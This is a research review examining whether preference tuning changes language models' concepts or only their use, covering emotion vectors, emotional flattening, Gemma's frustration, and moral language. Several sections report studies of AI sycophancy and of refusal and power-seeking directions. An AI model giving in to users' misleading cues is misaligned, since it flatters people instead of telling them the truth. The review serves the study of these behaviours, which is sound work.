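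### When the table itself is unreliable

The sixth family in Jeong's study, Gemma-3 1B, looks like an exception because its base and instruct tables correlated at only 0.190. Jeong suggests that tuning reorganises emotion concepts only when pretraining has left them undeveloped, but presents this as a hypothesis because it rests on one model.

The low correlation may come from the measurement instead. Jeong calculated each model's anisotropy, the average cosine between its activations for twenty unrelated sentences such as "Today is Tuesday." For the Gemma base model it was 0.997, so the activations differed in direction by only about 4°. When activations are this similar, numerical errors can be larger than the differences between emotions. The Gemma base table correlated at 0.17 to 0.25 with the table of every other model in the study, so we can learn little about tuning from its 0.190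 correlation with the instruct version. The model also became numerically unstable in its later layers at the precision Jeong used, and Jeong recommends repeating the analysis at a different precision.

Jeong points out that rescaling each table, by subtracting a baseline from every similarity and dividing by the spread, can't correct for anisotropy. The similarities stay in the same order, so their rank correlation with another table doesn't change. Researchers would have to correct the activations themselves, for example by removing the directions that all the activations share before computing the cosines. Jeong advises reporting anisotropy alongside every correlation and treating comparisons as unreliable when it exceeds about 0.95. A study of rated words would need this check at each layer of both checkpoints.

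The results also depend on how researchers obtain the activations. Jeong had two instruct models write stories about each emotion and recorded activations midway through. The resulting tables correlated with the reading-based ones at only 0.09 for Mistral and 0.36 for Llama 3.1. Changing eight settings of the writing procedure, including the prompts and the layer, produced almost unrelated tables. Lower numerical precision also changed the tables considerably.

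These effects are probably overstated. The procedure produced ten stories from each of five templates, but it always chose the most likely next token, which normally gives the same story every time. Each emotion may therefore have had only five distinct stories. The paper also defines one condition in two incompatible ways, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of precision.

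The comparison of the base and instruct models covers only reading. If tuning mainly changes how a model uses its concepts, the difference may be clearer when the model is writing. A study of the two views should therefore record both checkpoints during reading and writing, with identical settings for each checkpoint.

### Evidence from SFT and training on checkable tasks

Much of the evidence that tuning keeps concepts intact comes from training that doesn't involve preferences. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on the same mathematics problems, one version by SFT on full solutions and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

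They compared each version with the base model using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that they fit to both models' activations at once. It learns one list of features, but each feature has a separate vector for rebuilding the activations of each model. If these vectors are $w_{\text{base}}$ and $w_{\text{tuned}}$, the score

$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert w_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}$$

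is about 0.5 for a feature that the models share and close to 1 for one that only the tuned model has. Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced many features that were specific to the tuned model and lost some that the base model had. Reinforcement learning did much less of both, and mostly changed the strength of shared features.

In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues looked for features that became more active on questions that only the reinforcement-learning model answered correctly. When they set these features to a high value in the base model, it answered between 12% and 56% of those questions correctly, depending on the model and the test. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge but did not activate it. Chance could explain part of the gain, since on a four-option question, a model that switches at random from a wrong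 answer to one of the other three will be right a third of the time. Qwen2.5-7B's 56% on science questions is well above that.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, provide evidence that concepts and behaviour can change together. They trained four chat models further on mathematics or programming and tracked seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each concept, they measured the distance between the average activations for positive and negative examples. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this distance for several concepts, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it. Across checkpoints, the change in distance correlated with the change in the matching behaviour, with strengths from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

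The correlations are strong but open to other explanations. Successive checkpoints from one training run aren't independent, and two measures that both drift during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Elcock and colleagues attribute the negative correlations for power-seeking and sycophancy to how the direction or the behaviour score is signed. They also found that some behaviours partly recovered later in SFT while the activations kept moving away from their starting point, so behaviour and activations don't always change together.

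The distance measure can't show which of the two views is right, because a smaller distance between refusing and complying could mean either that the model's distinction between them has changed or that the model activates the same distinction less strongly.

### Where sycophancy comes from

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result against the idea that tuning inherits everything. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that a wrong answer seems right. In five model families, they selected questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, then computed a direction from the cases where it kept its correct answer despite the cue to those where it switched to the answer the cue suggested.

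Four of the five base models rarely gave in. To look for the same distinction in their activations, Gupta and colleagues labelled each question by whether the instruct version had given in. They then measured how often the base model's direction ranked a question where the instruct version gave in above one where it resisted, where 0.5 is chance. After they subtracted what the direction could predict from the questions without cues, the base signal was only 0.01 to 0.09, compared with 0.20 to 0.31 above chance in the instruct models. The base and instruct directions were also nearly unrelated, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning amplifies the direction three- to fivefold and reorients it.

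The two sets of numbers aren't quite comparable, because the researchers subtracted the questions-only prediction from the base signal but not from the instruct signal. Measuring both from chance gives a similar ratio, about 3.6 on average over six types of cue. But the base models already scored 0.70 on the cue closest to ordinary sycophancy, where the user suggests an answer, compared with 0.83 for the instruct models. On the other five cues, the base models averaged 0.54, close to chance. Using the instruct models' labels also puts the base models at a disadvantage, since the labels describe what a different set of weights did.

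Someone who thinks tuning leaves concepts intact can accept most of this. The direction separates giving in to a user's opinion from resisting it, so it describes what a model does with the opinion. A base model might represent the opinion well without acting on it. A new direction for acting on it is evidence that tuning can build new internal structure, but not that tuning altered the concepts the model already had.

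Preference tuning doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis on the published stages of OLMo 2. The rate of giving in rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, and the directions after SFT already had an average cosine of 0.83 with the final ones. Qwen 2.5 doesn't fit the overall pattern, because its base model gave in more often than its instruct version. This might be because its developers used earlier instruct models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it.

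### Evidence from preference tuning itself

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to show more or less repetition, and more or less sycophancy, using SFT, DPO from the base model, or SFT followed by DPO. The average angle between the behaviour's directions $U$ before and after training was 25.1° for SFT and 7.6° for DPO from the base model. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite and reward-based training tends to reweight, although all the reward-based runs in this comparison used DPO.

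DPO may have preserved the directions partly because it changed the behaviour less. On the first of two behaviour scores for sycophancy, the SFT run meant to increase sycophancy ended at 0.886 and the run meant to reduce it ended at 0.442. The corresponding DPO runs ended at 0.370 and 0.342. Comparing the methods at equal changes in behaviour would be fairer.

When DPO followed SFT, as it normally does, the directions ended up further from those of the base model than after SFT alone in all four settings, at 32.8° on average. Wang and colleagues also tried to measure what had changed, if not the directions, but their estimates of how often the model occupied the relevant states, and of how strongly those states affected its output, depended on the method. The evidence that DPO preserves directions is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular change in use.

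Specht and colleagues studied Tülu 3 at each stage of training, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They ran Wikipedia text through each checkpoint and sorted 100,000 token positions at each layer into clusters, which they treated as concepts. Then they scored how similarly pairs of checkpoints grouped the tokens. Scores stayed above 0.8 throughout, apparently because most concepts form in pretraining. The largest change came with SFT. They also cite a finding that DPO left about 81% of the SFT model's parameters unchanged.

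In most comparisons, agreement dropped between layers 14 and 15, in the middle of the network, and stayed lower until about layer 22. Specht and colleagues matched clusters between the SFT and DPO checkpoints at both of those layers. At layer 14, the best matches made sense and mostly involved grammatical or structural words. At layer 15, more clusters had no match, and one of the higher-ranked pairs matched a cluster of name beginnings with a cluster of equality symbols. They take this as evidence that DPO changed the concepts at layer 15.

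Clustering noise could produce the same pattern. The method leaves roughly 60% of tokens in later layers outside any cluster, and layer 15 may be harder to divide consistently. Clustering the same checkpoint twice with different random seeds would show how many poor matches arise without training. Scores of this kind are also well above zero for unrelated clusterings, so a score of 0.8 leaves more room for change than it seems to.

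*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that preference tuning has no single effect. Sinha, Garg and colleagues applied six methods to three instruct models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and tested how well a linear probe could separate preferred responses from rejected ones.

| Method | How it learns | Effect on the model's internal features |
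|---|---|---|
| PPO | reinforcement learning, as in standard RLHF | largely preserved |
| SimPO | response pairs, without a reference model | largely preserved |
| KTO | single responses labelled good or bad | preferred and rejected responses easier to separate |
| GRPO | rewards relative to a group of responses | easier to separate |
| DPO | response pairs, with a reference model | shared features rotated; harder to separate in two models |
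| ORPO | response pairs, combined with SFT | features weakened; harder to separate in two models |

The DPO result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the experiments differ. Sinha and colleagues started from instruct models and used general preference data, while Wang and colleagues started from a base model and trained one behaviour at a time. The ORPO result partly reflects damage to the model. Llama's average score on a test of conversation quality fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so its features may have weakened because the model no longer works properly.

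There are other reasons for caution. Sinha and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention layers, which limits what tuning could change. They say their autoencoders had 4,096 features, but they track features numbered 6,910 and 15,132. They also note that the pressure on crosscoders to use few features at a time can by itself create features that seem specific to one model. This could also have inflated the number of SFT-specific features that Shi and colleagues found.

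### Telling the two views apart

Tuning can rotate the whole space without changing any relation between concepts, so a change in a concept's direction isn't enough to show that the concept itself changed. In an exploratory LessWrong post on OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that SFT sharply changed the directions for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and financial crime, but most of the relations between them stayed about the same. Privacy violations and hate speech moved somewhat closer to harm in general, which makes them better candidates for concepts that tuning changed.

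For rated words, the views make different predictions about several measurements:

| Measurement | If tuning changes the concept | If tuning changes only its use |
|---|---|---|
| The word's similarities to other words | they change more than they do between two sets of sentences in one checkpoint | they stay within that range |
| The concept's activation in prompts that don't call for it | no particular prediction | it rises or falls |
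| Pushing activations along the earlier concept direction, after allowing for any overall rotation | the push no longer has its usual effect | it still works, but more or less strongly |

Measuring similarity and activation separately is necessary because a single score, such as Saha and colleagues' T1, can mix them.

The first row has a further problem, because a change in activation can itself alter how similar two words are. Suppose a model represents *spoon* by a kitchen feature, *murder* by a danger feature, and *knife* by equal amounts of both. If the features are at right angles, the cosine between *knife* and each of the other words is 0.71. Now suppose tuning doubles the strength of the danger feature wherever it occurs. The cosine between *knife* and *murder* rises to 0.89, and the cosine between *knife* and *spoon* falls to 0.45. Neither feature has changed direction, so this is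 reweighting, but a regression on $D_i$ would show a change in the concept of a knife.

To handle this, the team could test whether changes in feature strength account for the new similarities. It would break down the earlier checkpoint's activations into features and fit one multiplier per feature to best reproduce the later similarities among half of the words. It would then use those multipliers to predict the similarities among the other half. If the predictions are as accurate as the noise allows, reweighting is enough to explain the new similarities. If they fail mostly for words with high morality ratings, tuning has probably changed those concepts in a way that turning existing features up or down can't reproduce.

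## Does preference tuning flatten emotion?

People often describe chatbots as emotionally flat, and researchers often blame preference tuning. Some evidence supports this view. In one model family, the share of emotionally neutral sentences in stories rose at each stage of training, and one large model became gloomier and less excitable. We don't yet know whether preference tuning also weakens a model's response to the difference between good and bad things, mostly because researchers have measured something else.

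### Four changes that share a name

"Flattening" can mean at least four changes. Average valence could shift, making everything sound a little sadder or more cheerful. Arousal could fall, so that the model writes *displeased* instead of *furious* and *content* instead of *ecstatic*. The model could respond less to differences in valence, so that good and bad news get more similar replies, and only this change is emotional flattening in the strict sense. Or the output could become less varied, so that the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

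Suppose people rate words from 1 to 9, with a midpoint of 5, and the model's valence $m$ for a word depends on the human rating $h$ as

$$m = 5 + b(h - 5).$$

The slope $b$ is how much the model's valence changes when the human rating increases by one point. The numbers in the table are invented, with a slope of 0.9 before tuning.

| | Word rated 8 | Word rated 5 | Word rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
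| Before tuning | 7.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Average valence falls by 0.5 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Slope falls to 0.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Arousal falls | 7.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Repeated answers vary less | 7.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

When the slope falls to 0.6, every word moves a third of the way towards the midpoint. The words keep their order and relative spacing, so their correlation with human ratings stays the same, and a team that reported only correlations would miss the shift.

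In practice a model's valences also scatter around the line. If the scatter stays the same size while the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a correlation of 0.90 drops to about 0.81. But extra scatter with no flattening could cause the same drop, so a study has to report the slope, the average valence and the scatter.

Arousal needs to be measured separately from valence, although in real text it would rarely fall without valence also changing. A model that replaces *ecstatic* with *content* and *furious* with *displeased* lowers arousal, but it also makes both positive and negative valence less extreme.

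### What researchers cite for flattening

Researchers sometimes cite evidence for one of these changes as support for another. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) write that models tuned with RLHF often suffer from emotional flattening, and cite two papers. One, by Kirk and colleagues, found that RLHF makes a model's outputs less diverse than SFT does, which is the fourth change. The other, by Ibrahim and colleagues, is about training models to be warm and empathetic, which adds emotional expression. According to its title, this training makes models less reliable and more sycophantic.

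The experiments in the paper don't fill this gap, because they include only instruct models. Yong and colleagues added emotion vectors to the activations of three such models, and at the strongest setting the scores GPT-4o gave their output for emotional intensity rose by 17% to 21% on average. This shows that the models could write more emotionally than they do by default, but it isn't evidence that tuning made them write less emotionally. Without the added vectors, the scores averaged about 70 out of 100, which isn't obviously flat.

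### Claude before and after post-training

In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detailed internal comparison, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The team chose 171 emotion words, from *happy* to *brooding*, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character who feels each emotion, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

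The team then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They computed each emotion's vector by averaging over all its stories and subtracting the mean over all emotions. These vectors still contained some information unrelated to emotion. To reduce it, the team found the directions along which activations vary most in neutral dialogues and removed enough of them from every vector to cover half of that variation.

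The vectors respond to meaning as well as to individual words. When a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active in later layers for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although only one digit differed. The vectors also affect the model's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely.

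Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the emotion vectors vary most. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older human rating study, positions along the first direction correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and positions along the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66. With only 45 words, the 95% intervals are fairly wide, running from about 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and from 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal.

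To see what post-training changed, the team gave the base model and the post-trained model the same prompts. Some were neutral questions, and others were challenging, such as lavish praise, a message from a user who had cut off friends and family in favour of the chatbot, or a question about how Claude feels about Anthropic retiring it. The team measured how closely each model's activations matched each emotion vector at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins.

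The base and post-trained models' emotional profiles correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The pattern of shifts across emotions from the base model to the post-trained one was similar for both kinds of prompt (a correlation of 0.90), though the shifts were somewhat larger on challenging prompts. Post-training increased the activation of *brooding*, *reflective*, *vulnerable*, *gloomy* and *sad*, and reduced that of *playful*, *exuberant*, *enthusiastic*, *spiteful* and *obstinate*.

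The replies changed in the same direction. When told it was basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered before disagreeing. The finished model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

These results support two of the four changes, a fall in average valence and in arousal. The emotions that lost activation include both pleasant and unpleasant ones, but most are high-energy. That pattern fits lower arousal better than a simple shift from positive to negative.

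They are weaker evidence about the slope. If post-training had mainly shrunk the model's response to emotional content, the shifts on charged prompts should have looked quite different from those on neutral ones, but a correlation of 0.90 suggests they were similar. However, the challenging prompts mix flattery with loneliness and threats to the model's existence, so pooling them could cancel opposite changes. On the praise prompt, post-training lowered *jubilant* and raised *gloomy*, which moved the model's response to a pleasant prompt closer to neutral. A similar shift on an upsetting prompt would move the response further from neutral. Separate averages for pleasant and unpleasant prompts would show whether the distance between them had shrunk.

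Activations at the colon also reflect the reply the model is about to produce. In the finished model, they correlated at 0.87 with activations during the reply, compared with only 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. The shift may therefore be in the tone of that reply, and not in how the model represents the user's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the differences grew in later layers, which fits this reading. Because they compared a base model with a finished one, the shift could come from any stage of post-training.

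*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* offers a possible reason for lower arousal. Pushing activations towards low arousal raised the refusal rate on one benchmark from 8% to 86%, and pushing them towards high arousal made sycophancy more common. Training that rewards refusals and discourages flattery might therefore lower arousal as a side effect. However, the experiment shows only that changing arousal changes refusals, and the explanation also requires that training a model to refuse more lowers its arousal.

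### Whether the vectors keep their meaning

Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors for both models and assumed that each vector means the same thing in both. They didn't test whether the base model represents *gloomy* along a different direction. They justify the assumption by saying that their own results make sense under it and that Anthropic had already found representations to be stable across the post-training of Sonnet 4.5.

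Measuring both models along the finished model's vector for an emotion could hide flattening if the base model represents that emotion in a different direction. Suppose the two directions are 30° apart. The base model's response would appear at only 87% of its true size, because the cosine of 30° is 0.87. If post-training weakened the response by 13%, the two models would look identical.

Something other than emotion could also cause a consistent shift. Post-training teaches the model that an assistant's reply follows this colon, which might add the same vector to the activations there for every prompt. If that vector overlapped with *gloomy*, the "gloomy" reading would rise by a similar amount everywhere, and the shifts would correlate strongly between neutral and challenging prompts. The changes in the replies make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the published examples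 all had large internal shifts.

Other studies of emotion don't settle whether the assumption holds. Jeong found that tuning barely changed the similarities between emotions in most model families, but a rotation of the whole space would preserve those similarities even though a fixed vector would no longer match its emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) concludes that base models already encode emotion and that alignment training reorganises the geometry of that encoding, making it easier to match an emotion across contexts. If that also happened in Claude, some vectors would fit one version better than the other.

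*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) avoided the assumption by training a new probe for each model to distinguish six emotions and a neutral category in Reddit-style posts. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 75.7% in the base model to 76.5% in the tuned one, and to 80.6% when the post was in the tuned model's chat format. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 76.1% to 73.7% on plain text but rose to 77.2% in the chat format. Probes could still detect the emotions after tuning, and the format affected accuracy about as much as the training did. But a newly trained probe can adjust to weaker activations, so its accuracy could stay the same even if tuning had halved the differences between emotions.

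The direct solution is to extract emotion vectors from each checkpoint separately, using the same stories, and compare the vectors before comparing activations. Measuring activations on third-person text would also help. If gloomy emotions are more active in a tuned model only when it is about to speak as the assistant, the shift is specific to that role and not a general change in the model's emotion concepts.

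### The same axes in open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers have repeated the extraction on models they can download. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used the base version of Gemma-2-27B and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first direction correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72, and the second with human ratings of arousal at 0.67. A model can therefore arrange emotions much as people do without preference tuning.

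The difference between 0.72 in base Gemma and 0.81 in tuned Claude can't be attributed to tuning, because the two models come from different developers and families, and with 45 words the intervals overlap widely. A correlation also wouldn't show a difference in slope.

Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated because it appeared only when using all 171 emotions and late layers. Valence was already visible in Gemma's static token embeddings, with a correlation of 0.48, while arousal started at 0.18 and emerged only as the model processed the context.

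In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), two tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, reached valence correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 at their best layers. Arousal correlations reached 0.45 at most and depended on which model had written the stories. Both models exceeded 0.40 with Gemma's stories, but neither exceeded 0.21 with those by Apertus. A team that let each checkpoint write its own stories could therefore conclude that tuning had lowered the arousal correlation when only the stories had changed.

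The two models also differed in where valence appeared. In Apertus, it was absent from the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked at or before about 40% of the network's depth, then faded. This is another reason to compare checkpoints at every layer.

Hollowell found another problem with combining emotion vectors and rated words. Even in documents that contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector's activation peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. The activation at the word *grief* may therefore be a poor indicator of how strongly a passage about grief activates the model's "grief" vector, so a study should also record activations on the surrounding tokens.

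### A model that became more distressed

Post-training doesn't always make a model calmer. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders gave models impossible puzzles and ordinary questions, then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more). The figure was below 1% for every model tested outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

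To trace the source of the frustration, the team compared base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models don't reliably answer chat prompts, so each model continued a partly written reply. The openings came from 20 frustrated Gemma replies, which Claude had paraphrased to reduce any advantage for Gemma's style. The base models behaved similarly, but Gemma's instruct version expressed more frustration than its base version, while the instruct versions of Qwen and OLMo expressed less than theirs. From calm openings, 6% of the Gemma instruct model's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the other two instruct models.

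Gemma and Claude both became more negative in some situations, but Claude lost energy while Gemma became more agitated. Anyone who claims that post-training by itself flattens emotion has to explain why Gemma became more agitated.

Soligo and colleagues then ran a small DPO experiment, which isolates preference tuning better than most of the other evidence. They paired 280 frustrated replies to number puzzles with calm replies to the same puzzles and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including text questions unlike anything in the training data. SFT on 650 calm replies didn't work. A little preference tuning can have a large and general effect on expressed emotion. The direction of that effect depends on which replies the developers prefer.

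Tuning seems to change more than the model's wording. DPO barely worked when the team trained only the weights from layer 40 onwards, but training layers 30 to 35 alone worked almost as well as training every layer. Signs of negative emotion in the middle layers also fell, even while the model read highly frustrated text. Yet its score on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, didn't get worse. This roughly fits the view that tuning changes how a model uses its knowledge of emotion, lowering the activation but leaving the knowledge intact.

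The model's calm also depended on the text it was continuing. When the team started it in the middle of an extreme breakdown, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same share as for the base model.

The tests measured only negative emotion, so they can't show which of the four changes DPO caused. Gemma may have become calmer about everything, or less responsive to anything emotional. Measuring its replies to good news before and after the same training would distinguish the two.

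### Stories and summaries

The best evidence that tuning makes writing more neutral comes from fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human short stories partway through and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. A classifier then gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, including neutral. Neutral sentences made up 13.2% of the base model's continuations, 35.0% after SFT, 43.1% after DPO and 45.1% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They made up 28.7% of the human stories.

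The largest jump, from the base model to SFT, is the hardest to interpret because the base model received only the story, while the later checkpoints received a chat prompt with an instruction. The format stayed the same from SFT to DPO, so it is fairly safe to attribute that rise of 8.1 percentage points to preference tuning. The base model was much less neutral than people are, so some movement towards neutral would have made it more human-like. But the SFT model was already more neutral than people, and DPO increased the gap.

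Conflict, surprise and curiosity declined, while the other groups of emotions stayed fairly stable. Surprise and curiosity are energetic without being especially pleasant or unpleasant, so this looks more like lower arousal than a smaller slope. Li and colleagues also found that the continuations of *New Yorker* fiction, amateur stories and workshop exercises became increasingly alike. By the last stage, the differences in style between the three had shrunk by more than 90% compared with the human originals.

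If the continuations' emotional content converged as completely as their style, that would be true flattening, because it would no longer depend on how emotional the story's opening was. One could test this by plotting each continuation's emotional intensity against the opening's and comparing the slopes at SFT and DPO.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, compared SFT with preference tuning on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. The variance of sentiment scores across summaries was 0.210 after SFT. It was between 0.141 and 0.168 after DPO, depending on $\beta$, and between 0.073 and 0.184 after PPO, the method behind standard RLHF. Three annotators also found the RLHF summaries more neutral than the SFT ones.

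If compression towards the midpoint were the only cause, the DPO results would correspond to a slope 11% to 18% lower than after SFT, because variance falls with the square of the slope. But variance can also fall because the summaries express fewer random feelings that weren't in the source. Comparing each summary's sentiment with its source's would distinguish the two causes.

The results themselves also have problems. Krasitskii and colleagues report that PPO reduced variance by 30–40%, but their figures give reductions of 12%, 42% and 65% for the three values of $\beta$. The trend is also odd, because a larger $\beta$ ties the model more closely to the SFT version, so the variance should move back towards 0.210 as $\beta$ grows. Instead, it fell further under both PPO and DPO.

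The paper attributes about 82% of the pressure against emotional words to the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. But in its table, the positive and negative shares for each part of the objective add up to 1, so the 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own influence. The corresponding figure for the reward model is 58%. The table doesn't show how much of the total pressure came from each. Summaries probably did become more neutral, but the reported sizes of the change and the explanation for it deserve little weight.

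### Associations, ratings and replies

In some tasks, tuned models are more emotionally extreme than people. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, asked three models what each of 20 very positive and 20 very negative Slovene words reminded them of. They scored the answers with a Slovene valence lexicon that runs from 0 to 1 and compared them with associations from human volunteers.

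| | Positive cues | Negative cues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| GaMS-9B, a Slovene model | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The models' answers were further from the middle of the scale than people's, except that GaMS was slightly less positive than people on positive cues. The difference between the two groups of cues was about a third larger for Llama and Claude than for people, which is the opposite of flattening.

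Vintar and Javoršek suggest that people often answer with an antonym, such as *safe* for *dangerous*, and that models almost never do. An antonym's valence is on the other side of the midpoint, so it pulls the average towards the midpoint. If people's other answers were as extreme as the models', antonyms would need to make up about 13% of human answers to explain the whole difference. The human answers also included many odd personal associations, which would have the same effect. The models' steeper slope may therefore come more from their predictability than from stronger emotion. The study also didn't include base models, so it can't show whether tuning made the slope steeper or shallower.

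Ratings show how the fourth change can occur without the third. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had five models rate words and images in 20 separate runs each. GPT-4o's ratings of words correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. But for every model and scale, the 20 runs varied less on each item than human raters did, which is unsurprising because running one model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people.

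These ratings can't show the slope, because the prompt told the models to use the full range of the scale, which could completely hide a compressed response. As with response bias in general, a model's rating is not a direct measure of what the model represents.

It is less clear what the slope should be for replies than for summaries. A summary of a furious complaint should probably sound furious, but a good reply to a frightened person is often calm. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) reports that GPT-4 softened negative tone and sugar-coated bad news on everyday questions. On sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, its answers stayed neutral whatever the user's tone. A slope near zero on those topics would count as flattening, though many users may want it. The paper attributes the pattern to alignment but does not compare GPT-4 with an earlier checkpoint. Soligo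 and colleagues cite a similar finding by Xu and colleagues, that models move negative content towards neutral and that Gemma preserves the most negative emotion.

Tuned models clearly still distinguish good news from bad. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested three small instruct models on matched sets of messages, such as an acceptance to a PhD programme, a rejection, and a neutral message about an email from the programme. Venkatesh scored the start of each reply by how much more probable words like *congratulations* and *wonderful* were than a second list of words. Compared with the neutral message, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it in 69% to 85% of the matched sets. This result is stronger than the paper claims, because Venkatesh treats 50% as chance, but both changes have to go the right way, and two independent coin flips would do that only 25% of the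 time.

This design comes close to a test of flattening. A researcher would need to run it on an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it, then compare how far apart each checkpoint's responses to good and bad news are. The scoring would also have to change, because the second list mixes neutral words (*okay*, *noted*, *fine*) with *sorry*. A model that answered a rejection with a flat "noted" would score low, as if it had responded with sadness. Separate lists of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant words would fix this, and human valence norms could supply them.

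The messages could also range from a minor disappointment to a bereavement, with people rating each event beforehand. The slope of the model's response against those ratings would measure flattening directly, and its response to an event at the midpoint would show any overall shift in tone. Sampling many replies to each message would measure variety, and scoring them for arousal would show whether that changed too. Each checkpoint should both answer as the assistant and continue a third-person story about the same event, because Claude's shift might appear only when it speaks as the assistant.

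## Does safety training make models moralize?

Nobody has shown that it does so in general. In the largest comparison of base and instruct models, tuning sharpened some moral distinctions in one model family and blurred them in another. When users describe their own bad behaviour, chatbots often criticise them too little. But few researchers have measured moralizing directly, partly because the word covers three different claims about tuned models:

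- They use more moral words, such as *dignity* and *rights*.
- They offer moral judgements that nobody asked for.
- They represent more concepts as moral, so that *diet*, say, ends up closer to *honesty* and *theft* than it was before tuning. A convenient name for this is over-extension.

Evidence that a model uses moral words, passes judgement, or represents a subject as a moral issue doesn't establish either of the other two. A model that discusses euthanasia will use many moral words because the subject requires them. The sentence "You may want to ask yourself whether you should be doing this" passes judgement without one obviously moral word. A model could also represent a subject as a moral issue without commenting on its morality, if its training also discouraged lectures.

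### Moral vocabulary

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six classic moral dilemmas, such as the trolley problem. It reports that RLHF-trained models use a substantially richer moral vocabulary than "base or coding-tuned" ones, with more terms for rights, dignity and fairness.

None of the 13 models that Kasat and colleagues list is a base model, so the study can't show what RLHF added. That leaves the comparison between ordinary RLHF models and coding-tuned models, and Qwen3-30B Coder is the only obvious coding-tuned model on the list. The ordinary RLHF models also wrote longer answers, averaging 241 words against 198 for the coding-tuned models, and a longer answer has room for more different words. The team mentions correcting for length only for reasoning-tuned models, whose answers averaged 387 words. After that correction, the reasoning-tuned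 models' vocabulary largely overlapped with that of the ordinary RLHF models. The team describes the causal role of RLHF as unproven.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) has a better comparison, between a model's answers on its first and second pass through the same dilemmas during reinforcement learning. The model moved from exploring a problem to giving verdicts. It used *because* less often and made more claims about what we "must" do. Its sentence structure also became simpler, even after controlling for sentence length. Reward training can therefore make a model's moral style more categorical, but this training specifically rewarded moral argument, which is rare in ordinary preference data.

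Both studies used moral dilemmas, where moral language is appropriate. To test for moralizing, researchers would have to count moral words in answers on topics that don't call for them, such as cooking or spreadsheets.

### Judgements that people ask for

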